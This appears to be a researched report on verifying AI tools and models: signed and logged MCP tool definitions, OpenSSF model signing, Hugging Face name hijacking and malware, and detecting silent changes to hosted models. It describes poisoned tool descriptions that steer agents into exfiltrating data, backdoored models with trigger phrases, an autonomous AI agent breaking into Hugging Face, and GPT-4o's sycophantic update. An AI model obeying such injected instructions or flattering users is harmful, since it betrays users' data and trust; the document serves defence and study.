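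ETDI's own example of a rug pull is a "Daily Wallpaper" tool whose provider rewrites the server code to search the user's documents for financial files. The provider can do this without changing the tool's definition, so the signature stays valid. ETDI suggests adding a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. But a wallpaper tool that secretly copies files can keep the same contract. OAuth scopes help only if the tool needs OAuth permission to reach the files, and a program on the user's computer can often read them directly.

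The three researchers published a modified version of MCP's Python software kit to show that the design is feasible. Their paper contains no experiments, so it does not establish how much delay the checks add or how often users would see a new prompt. It lists both as obstacles, along with managing keys.

### What MCP and its registry have adopted

By late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol listed 46 accepted or final proposals for changing the protocol or its procedures, none of which concerns signing tool definitions or pinning their hashes. An open proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for software that sits between agents and tool servers, describes an early implementation in which an administrator approves each hash. It rejects automatic approval of the first hash as a security risk.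 A published hash adds little on its own, since a server that changes a description can publish a matching new hash. The client or gateway has to calculate the hash itself and compare it with the approved one.

A finalized MCP extension lets servers deliver skills, which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares to shipping the manual with the product. This gives an attacker more text to change, because a server can rewrite a skill's instructions as easily as a tool's description. A pin that covers only tool definitions would miss the change.

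The official MCP registry has stricter rules about names and versions. Publishers must prove they control a domain or account before using a name based on it. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, the registry checks that an npm package contains the same server name as its registry entry. These checks should stop someone like phanpak, who published the fake postmark-mcp, from listing it under a name based on Postmark's domain, but not from listing it under a name of their own.

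According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers to its registry must give each version a unique number and cannot edit a version's entry afterward or delete a server. These rules resemble those of a transparency log, but the documentation describes no inclusion or consistency proofs, so users have to trust the registry's operator to uphold them. The registry is still in preview, and its operators warn that they may reset the data. StackOne points out that the entry for a remote server contains only a web address. Entries for one package format, MCPB, must include the file's hash, which clients check before installation but the registry does not.

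### Signing projects outside the protocol

*Tool Metadata Poisoning* introduces CTMS, a specification with working code. The publisher signs seven fields of a tool's definition with Sigstore, which records the signature in its public log. The client recalculates the hash of those fields and blocks the tool if the hash doesn't match. In a demonstration, CTMS accepted an unchanged tool and blocked four altered ones, including a weather tool with an extra parameter for the model to fill with the user's recent messages. Any comparison of complete hashes would have given the same results, so the demonstration confirms that the code works but not that the system would be reliable in daily use.

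Two of its settings could undermine it. The fast offline check compares hashes without verifying the signature, so a hijacked server could pass it by supplying an altered definition with a matching manifest. Naming the expected publisher is also optional, and if none is named, the client would accept an attacker's own Sigstore signature.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every message as well as the tool definitions. The signature can also include the address allowed to serve the tool, which prevents another server from reusing a genuine signed definition. The draft's summary describes a signature over the full tool object, but the procedure signs only the name, description, input schema and author's address. An attacker could therefore remove the hint that a tool only reads data without invalidating the MCPS signature. CTMS detected this change in its demonstration.

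Other projects sign different things or store the record elsewhere. Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) describes signatures that a client can check without a network connection. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* uses Sigstore to sign agent cards, files that describe an agent to other software, because a system that verifies a running program's identity would not detect a substituted card. *ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026) proposes putting a hash of each tool's manifest on the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone could read it.

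### SCITT, a general standard for public statements

In their catalog of MCP threats, Shen and colleagues recommended an append-only log of all tool changes. Developers could now build one on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product.

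An issuer signs a statement, such as "this file is release 1.5", and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt that contains an inclusion proof. Users can check the receipt offline. The service must also log its admission rules, so an auditor can check whether it followed them.

Issuers can still log false statements, or log some and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise users to accept a statement only with a receipt from a service they trust. The standard does not cover how to revoke a stolen key or how people learn about new statements, so a tool publisher would still need a separate way to monitor the log.

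The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents on November 23, 2026. Many are about receipts for agents' actions, and one covers the origin of agent packages, but no title mentions tool definitions.

| Project | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ETDI | Demonstration code |
| SEP-1766 | Not accepted into MCP; MCP Hangar has built part of it |
| Official MCP registry | Running as a preview |
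| CTMS | Published specification and working code, looking for client developers to adopt it |
| MCPS | One person's draft, which the IETF has not adopted |
| Assay | Draft specification; the developers have not finished Sigstore signing and log checks |
| ERC-8257 | Draft |
| SCITT | Published standard, without a version specific to tool definitions |

### A tool definition as a log entry

A complete system would combine these pieces with the witnesses and monitors that certificate logs use. Suppose the remote error-report server runs at errors.example and its publisher wants to release version 7 of a tool called `search_errors`:

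1. The publisher puts the definition into canonical form and signs a statement with the server's address, the tool's name, the version number and the definition's hash. It sends the statement and the full text to the log.
2. The log server checks that the signing key belongs to the owner of errors.example. It adds the entry, collects cosignatures from witnesses and returns a receipt.
3. The tool server sends the receipt to clients along with the definition.
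4. The client hashes the definition it received. It checks the signature, the inclusion proof and the cosignatures, and confirms that the entry names the address it contacted. If any check fails, the model never sees the tool.
5. If the definition differs from the one the user approved, the client shows the difference and asks again.
6. A monitor on a separate machine reads every new entry for errors.example and alerts the publisher to any that doesn't match its release records.

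The inclusion proofs would be small. A log covering 20,000 servers, with ten tools each and 20 versions of every tool, would have 4 million entries, so each proof would need at most 22 hashes of 32 bytes, or 704 bytes.

The inclusion proof does not show that version 7 is the newest. If version 5 had a badly worded description that led models to delete records, an attacker could still send that version to a new user with its genuine receipt. A client that had already accepted version 7 would reject version 5, but a new client would need a recent signed statement of the current version, similar to the timestamp file in TUF.

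#### A hostile publisher

If the publisher turns hostile, it can sign and log a version 8 that contains harmful instructions. Existing users see the changed text and have to recognize the danger, as they would with a local pin. A new user's client can also fetch version 7 from the log and show what changed, whereas a local pin has no earlier version to compare. The publisher's monitor is useless here, but outside researchers can read version 8 as soon as the log publishes it. If the publisher restores the old text two days later, the signed version 8 stays in the log as evidence.

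#### A stolen key

An intruder who breaks into the tool server without the signing key cannot get a receipt for a changed definition, so clients reject it. An intruder who also has the key can log a harmful version 8 that looks genuine. Suppose the log publishes entries within a minute, the monitor reads it every five minutes, and the publisher's staff need half an hour to restore the server. The publisher learns of the theft within about six minutes, but clients can receive the harmful version for about 36. If clients refresh their tool lists every five minutes, most active ones will fetch it before the server is restored.

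Clients could avoid this by waiting a day before accepting any new version. The publisher would then need a way to log an objection, and clients would have to check for one before the day ended.

#### A targeted victim

A dishonest operator may want to show harmful text to a single customer. If the customer's client requires a receipt from the log, the operator has to publish the text where researchers can read it. However, the customer still sees an ordinary update request, and the log does not show who received which version.

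To hide the entry, the attacker would need a split view, which would require help from the log's operator and several witnesses. It would be much easier to put the instructions in the tool's answers, which the log doesn't cover.

### Where the design is hard to apply

If only the set of available tools varies with users' permissions, each tool can have its own log entry, just as it can have its own pin. Descriptions written for individual customers are harder to log. A database tool might list the customer's own tables in its description, so 10,000 customers would need 10,000 entries, each revealing part of that customer's database. A researcher reading them could not easily distinguish customization from an attack. The publisher could instead log a template with a gap for the table names, and the client could accept only short names without spaces in the gap. An attacker could still choose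 misleading names but could not insert several paragraphs of instructions.

Companies may also want to keep their internal tool definitions private, since these describe how their systems work. SCITT lets a company log only a document's hash. The company can still notice entries it did not make, but researchers can no longer read the text. Someone who guesses a short definition could confirm the guess by hashing it, so the company should add a secret random value before hashing. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the timing of entries can also reveal when a company builds and releases software. A private log avoids this and can still use outside witnesses, because they see only hashes, not the entries.

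Frequent harmless edits cause too many approval requests. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) tries to reduce these requests by sorting changes according to whether the agent can keep working. Some updates happen silently, new tools or parameters lead to a suggestion to reconnect, and only changes that break old calls make the agent stop. This sorting works for compatibility but is a poor guide to safety. The weather tool's extra parameter would not break any old calls, so the agent would keep working and mention that new features were available.

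A log lets people share the work of reviewing changes, because everyone receives the same text. A security company could review version 8 of a tool definition once and sign a statement about its hash. Clients that trust the company could then accept the update without asking their users. SCITT allows several issuers to make statements about the same item.

The log doesn't record a change to the server's code if the operator leaves the tool definition unchanged. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) describes a proposed MCP rule that a server must not change its behavior without a new version number, but a client can't check whether a remote operator follows it. For a local server, the log entry could include the package's hash, so each new release of postmark-mcp would have needed its own entry. For a remote server, the client would need either a hardware-signed report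 of the software running there or repeated tests of the tool's answers, though such tests can miss hidden copying.

### The case for isolation

Critics of signing argue that users should limit what a tool can do instead of checking whether its text has changed. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* with a validly signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool did its job but also kept confidential data from earlier calls, such as a salary sheet, and added it to its next request to an outside text-recognition service. The user's policy allowed the tool to contact that service, but not to send it salaries.

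The researchers ran the tool under Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and network addresses a tool can reach. MCPGuard-Dynamic's strongest configuration blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but never stopped the hidden leak. The researchers also generated 91 variants of the attack. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it through a permitted address.

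Their alternative, germline execution, runs each call in temporary copies of the tool made from a clean process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, so hidden code can still run but has no other user data to send. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9 to 74.5% of runs under the other defenses. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

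The case for isolation is strong for local tools that handle sensitive data, because it works even if nobody reads the log or the approval request. But Aun and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defense, and their proof assumes that the copies cannot communicate by other routes. A company also has to label its data and destinations correctly. Isolation requires control of the process that runs the tool, so a client cannot impose it on a server that another company operates. On such a server, the definition is one of the few things the client can inspect.

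Isolation would also have missed postmark-mcp. The server had to send its users' emails to Postmark, and the harmful line only added a blind copy to another address. Aun and colleagues state that their method does not prevent harmful commands sent to a permitted destination. ETDI's rules for individual calls would probably have missed it too, because the agent's call contained no blind copy. Blocking it would have required a narrower rule that inspected the server's outgoing requests, or a reviewer who compared the releases.

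Germline execution relies on signed, fixed releases. If a tool's requests change when it receives data that it should not send, the system can save the evidence. A third party can then rerun the same release and confirm the violation, if the tool behaves the same way each time. The signature ties the release to its publisher, who cannot easily blame the code on someone else.

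## Signed model files: the OpenSSF model-signing format

A reviewer can compare two versions of a tool definition by reading them, but not two versions of a language model, because its main files hold billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A user can still check who released the files and whether anyone has changed them since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a tool for this in April 2025 and named the underlying format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June.

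### Why models are awkward to sign

A model is a folder of files that includes the weights, usually split into pieces called shards, a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and a tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model processes. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face advised publishers to split weights into files of about 20 gigabytes and capped each file at 50 gigabytes. A terabyte of weights fills 50 files of 20 gigabytes.

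A publisher could pack the folder into one archive and sign that, but correcting one line of the configuration would then mean hashing and distributing the whole terabyte again. Signing each file separately avoids this but lets an attacker combine the newest weights with last year's tokenizer without invalidating any signature. SHA-256 processes a file piece by piece, so checking one large signature does not require loading the entire model into memory, although Red Hat says it does. Hashing is still slow, taking more than eight minutes for a terabyte at two gigabytes a second.

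Publishers also use several file formats, and Google warns that attackers can exploit some of them to hide code that runs when a user loads the model. OMS treats every file as plain bytes, so it works with any format.

### One signature over a list of hashes

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files. It works as follows:

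1. The publisher's program hashes each file in the folder. It can also hash a large file in pieces.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, using either a Sigstore login or the publisher's own key or certificate.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, normally `model.sig`. The model's own files stay as they were.
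5. After downloading the model, the user runs the tool on the folder and tells it which signer to expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a small model has three files. With shortened, made-up hashes, its manifest would be:

```
config.json          7c1e...
tokenizer.json       a90b...
model.safetensors    3f52...
```

The table shows how the check responds to different changes.

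| Change after signing | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters one byte of the weights | Fails, because the new hash is not 3f52... |
| Someone also edits the manifest to match | Fails, because the signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Someone swaps in the tokenizer from an older release | Fails, because that file has a different hash |
| Someone deletes `config.json` | Fails, because a listed file is missing |
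| Someone adds a program called `loader.py` | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Someone replaces all three files and `model.sig` with an older release | Passes, because the publisher signed that release too |

Red Hat demonstrated the deletion on one of IBM's Granite models, and the tool reported a signature mismatch. Version 1.1.0 added the option to ignore unsigned files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This is convenient for people who keep notes beside a model, but it also means the tool can ignore an added program, which can do as much harm as altered weights.

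Publishers can also leave files out of the manifest. An example in Sigstore's documentation omits the README, which contains the instructions that accompany a model. The publisher can then fix a typo without signing again, but an intruder can also rewrite the instructions without invalidating the signature, perhaps to tell users to run a harmful program from another site.

Replacing a release with an older one is a replay attack. TUF clients reject files older than those they have already seen, but OMS has no equivalent check, so a user who needs a particular release should record its hashes as well as its signer.

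#### When to check

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature when a publisher uploads a model to a hub, when a company chooses it for an application, and when anyone uses it to build another model. A check at download does not cover later changes to the files on the company's own disks, so the program that runs the model should check again each time it loads them. For a terabyte model, this adds about eight minutes to every start at the speed assumed above. Some companies will probably skip this check, or check once and then store the files where nobody can edit them.

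In version 1.0, the command-line program for checking signatures could report that verification had passed when it had failed, and it returned the exit code for success. An automated system that relied on that code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### What the public log adds

When a publisher signs through Sigstore, `model.sig` also includes proof that the signature is in the public log, Rekor. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model as if the company had approved it. The company can find that signature in the log because it appears under the company's identity.

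Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity and mentions a monitoring program that was still in development. The log records only signatures, so an attacker who uploads an altered model without signing it leaves no entry, and only users who require a signature will notice.

The tool can list the hashes of all the files in a folder, so two users can also compare lists to confirm that they hold the same model. Two laboratories that report different results for "the same" model could do this to learn whether their files differ. Comparing lists doesn't require the log, but the log helps a user who knows nobody else with a copy.

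Logging signatures in Rekor does not guarantee that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google writes that the log ensures this by making split-view attacks impossible. Rekor accepts any number of signatures from the same signer, whereas Go's checksum database holds one hash for each version of a module, and a second would be an error. A publisher could therefore sign a normal model and an altered one under the same name, log both and send the altered one to a single customer, whose check would pass. The log would contain the evidence, but somebody would have to notice two signatures where the publisher had announced one release.

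Publishers that sign with their own key or certificate get no log entry. Red Hat explains that their signature file contains only the public key or certificate, so a publisher whose key is stolen has no public list to search.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA began signing models before the first stable release. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and the catalog marks them with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA later adopted the same format for agent skills so that one signature covers a skill's instructions and scripts, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore.

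| Organization | What it signs | Who checks the signature |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Its own models in the NGC Catalog, with its own certificate | The user, by hand |
| IBM | Granite models, through Sigstore | The user, by hand |
| Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models | Models at upload, in a prototype | Kaggle; users can repeat the check |

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a signature check that users have to run themselves. NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the downloaded files with stored checksums, which catches a damaged download. To check the signature, the user has to find out which version NIM selected, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the tool. The certificate comes from an NGC address, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace both the model and the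 certificate. A company can avoid this by saving the certificate once and using that copy from then on.

IBM's *Signature verification* still describes model signing as experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing setups.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the major hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work an experiment. Kaggle's prototype automatically signs each model under the uploader's account, so authors don't have to learn anything new. However, it would also sign a harmful model that was altered between training and upload or uploaded from a stolen account. Sigstore recommends signing inside the training pipeline instead, which protects the model from the moment training ends but requires more work from the publisher.

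Version 1.1.1 of the tool, released on October 10, 2025, was labeled "alpha", meaning early software, in its package description. Google's 2025 announcement described plans to build the library into model hubs and training software. By these accounts, signing has become routine at NVIDIA, but careful users still have to check signatures by hand.

### Model names that change hands

Unit 42's warning about trusting a model's name came from an investigation of deleted Hugging Face accounts. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that anyone could register a deleted account's name, give a new model the old model's name, and receive requests from every program that still referred to the old model.

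In their fictional example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model receive an error, which gives users some warning. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and nothing seems to change. If DentalAI then deletes its old account, a stranger can register the name. The stranger's model takes priority over the redirect, so users start to download it without having seen an error.

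The researchers tested this on two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the environment that hosted it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to model names a stranger could register.

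The researchers told Google in February 2025, and it now scans every day for models without an author and blocks their deployment. The scan might miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion, because the author would appear to exist again. GitHub instead permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name if people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner changed names, according to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*.

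#### Pinning a Hugging Face model

Pinning a commit through the `revision` setting in Hugging Face's software would have protected the dental model's users. The download would have failed because the stranger's new repository would not contain that commit. A stranger who copied the original project's full history could supply the commit, but users would then get the original files.

Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security mistakes, has a rule called *B615* that flags any Hugging Face download without a commit hash, even if the script names a branch or a tag such as `v1.0.0`. According to *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry*, an NVIDIA library keeps a table of approved commits and by default refuses to load any model not in it.

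A pin depends on the downloading program to deliver the requested commit, which four coding agents failed to do in Plugin4Shell. A signature check recalculates every hash on the user's own machine, but it accepts any release from the right signer. Using both addresses most of these weaknesses.

Signatures and saved hashes also let users check model files independently after a break-in at the hub. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system got into part of Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models. Users can check this for themselves only if they have a hash or signature from before the intrusion.

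#### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated a genuine OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a program. On Windows, the program downloaded malware that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers named the function that downloaded the malware `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, as if it were a security check.

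The repository became the top trending project on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated the download count. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the project, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns.

Commit pins offered no protection, because the repository was malicious from the start and the program fetched its commands from a public website, where the attackers could change them without touching the repository. A signature check would have exposed the copy only if OpenAI had signed the genuine model and users knew to require that signature. The attackers could have signed their repository under their own identity, which would have reassured a user who looked only for a "signed" label.

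### Clean files from compromised training

In its guarantee for signed models, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the computers used for training. If an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, the publisher will sign the resulting model in good faith, and every user's check will pass. The model might behave normally until its input contains a phrase the attacker chose.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats a signature as a claim, possibly false, by a particular identity. Users decide whether they trust that identity before checking the signature, and can lower their trust in the signer if the claim proves false. This makes signatures more useful after a problem is found than before. Once researchers find a backdoor in a signed model, its manifest identifies exactly which files are affected, and any company can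 check whether it runs them.

### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Many people run modified versions of published models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. Both produce new weight files with new hashes, so the original signature cannot verify them.

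Attackers can exploit this. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical malicious code, under an account called anthfu. Several had names suggesting they were converted or distilled versions of well-known models (a distilled model is trained on a larger model's outputs). A user who downloads such a version expects its files to differ from the original, so a mismatch with the original publisher's signature would raise no suspicion.

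A converted model therefore needs a signature from whoever converted it and a record of its origin. A useful record would contain the hash of the original model, the conversion program and its settings, and the hash of the result. For quantization, a second person could repeat the conversion and compare hashes if the program gives the same output each time. Repeating a fine-tuning run takes much more computation and may not produce identical weights, so users would mostly have to trust the signer's account.

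The current format does not include such a record. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion among the tool's developers, ralphbean distinguishes the model signature from build provenance, which describes how the model was built, and from a bill of materials, which lists its training data and the models it came from. All three can use the same kind of signed statement. A fine-tuned model could carry all of them, and a company that later learned of a backdoor in the original model could search the bills of materials to find every model derived from it.

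These documents often arrive after the model is signed, for instance when an outside laboratory tests it. ralphbean (2025) therefore proposed in December that the tool leave them out of the manifest by default, so that adding a test report would not invalidate the model's signature. Each document would need its own signature. According to *Signing ML Artifacts*, the developers aim to support signed provenance in a future version of the library.

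## Hosted models that change behind an API: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anyone who downloads a signed model can check its files, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with a version that flattered people. It withdrew that version within a week and kept the name GPT-4o throughout.

### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It praised users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, to reduce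 the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first, and paying users followed later on April 29, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI traced the update's sycophancy to several training changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but it scored well on tests and a small group of trial users liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

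OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Users could notice the new tone but had no good way to find out what had changed. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2. It disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

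Outsiders tried to work out the cause themselves. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two versions. The comparison could reveal a change in the instructions, but not the retrained weights that OpenAI blamed.

ChatGPT users could not choose to stay on the older version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI promised more ways to adjust the model's personality but no choice of versions. On the company's forum, a user asked for a change log and a way to postpone or decline updates. Developers using OpenAI's API, by contrast, could request a dated version such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which the ChatGPT update did not replace. OpenAI also offered them `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an undated name for the model in ChatGPT, but developers who used it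 were not protected from the update.

### What a dated version holds fixed

A dated model name is a version pin that the provider enforces. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the documentation and contracts of five model developers and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. Four of the six offered pinned names, and their promises cover the model itself, mainly its weights. Anthropic made the firmest promise, but even that excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter an unchanged model's answers. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

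In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the system prompt and can change it overnight, as it did that Sunday. Developers who use an API normally write their own, although some companies that host open models add a default one without documenting it.

Facchini also tested whether a pinned model's behavior stayed the same. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini sent `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` the same 5,400 requests, which asked how much to invest in a startup and varied only the founder's name and university. In 2025, the model invested more in founders with French names than in those with White American names, but a year later this gap had disappeared. The advantage of an elite university shrank by about a fifth. Taken together, the changes in the nine measured effects were larger than chance would normally produce (p = 0.005), although no individual change passed the strictest test.

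A third round five weeks later was not detectably different from the second, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation. In 2025, however, Facchini's program did not save the version label that came with each answer. The answers also cannot show whether OpenAI changed the serving software, the settings or the model.

A pinned hosted model stops working when the provider retires it, whereas a user can store a pinned package and run it for years. The table gives the minimum notice of retirement that each company promised in its documentation, as of October 2026, for its generally available models, with one example from Facchini's study.

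| Company | Minimum notice | Example | Notice given | Time from release to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 3 months | 21 months |
| Google | None stated | `gemini-2.0-flash` | About 3.5 months | 16 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | `mistral-large-2411` | 3 months | About 18 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | `claude-fable-5-1` | Still active | At least 12 months |
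| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Only the removal date is known | About 9 months |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal compliance, but the company gave no reason for shortening it. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period for retiring one, so the promises exist only in documentation that the companies can edit.

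A model's name can also keep working after the model is no longer available. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, then eight weeks old, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Google announced this in its changelog, but programs that request the old name still get answers, with no error to alert their owners.

### Anthropic's serving faults

Answers can also change without anyone intending it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. On September 12, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place. A technical report followed on September 17. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the report described three separate faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained strange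 characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs its models on three hardware platforms, which makes such faults harder to avoid.

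A dated model name would not have protected anyone, because the weights had not changed. Anthropic also did not notice the faults for weeks, although it could inspect its own servers.

Hidden instructions have also changed without approval. This happened three times in 2025 to the version of xAI's Grok model on the social network X. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

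### Comparing two sets of answers

Statistical tests can sometimes detect a changed model from its answers alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model and the API, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

Single answers cannot settle this, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The test therefore measures how similar the answers are on average. Its similarity score, k, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If p and p′ are two answers from the reference and q and q′ are two from the API, the distance between the sources is:

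MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

E stands for the average over many pairs, and MMD for maximum mean discrepancy. The distance is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the API's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups.

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers match at 12 positions, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If the API served the reference model, all three averages would be about 12, and the distance would be about 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0.

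Chance alone can produce a small distance, so the tester needs to know how large a distance would be surprising. One method is to mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the distances from the random splits, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Nine companies offered these endpoints in the summer of 2024, all for versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one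 of them differed from the real Llama model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A failed test does not show why the answers differ. A company may have compressed the model or set a parameter wrongly without meaning to mislead anyone. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

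Outsiders cannot run a reference copy of GPT-4o or Claude. They can only compare new answers with ones they saved earlier from the same API, so they may detect a change but cannot tell whether the first version was the one advertised.

### Newer tests and what they found

Gao and colleagues' test is too expensive to repeat every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that uses log probabilities, which some APIs can return. These numbers express how likely the model considered each possible next token. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and compared the log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test, and could detect a single step of additional training.

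They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and two others did not answer, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This does not contradict Facchini's result from September 2026, because they stopped monitoring in December 2025 and had set their alarm to ignore small shifts. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

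A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes using only the text of the answers. Its method looks for short prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model noticeably shifts how often each one appears. Suppose a model answers such a prompt with "The" about half the time and "A" otherwise. If it later answers only "The", something has probably changed. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable text-only tests. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

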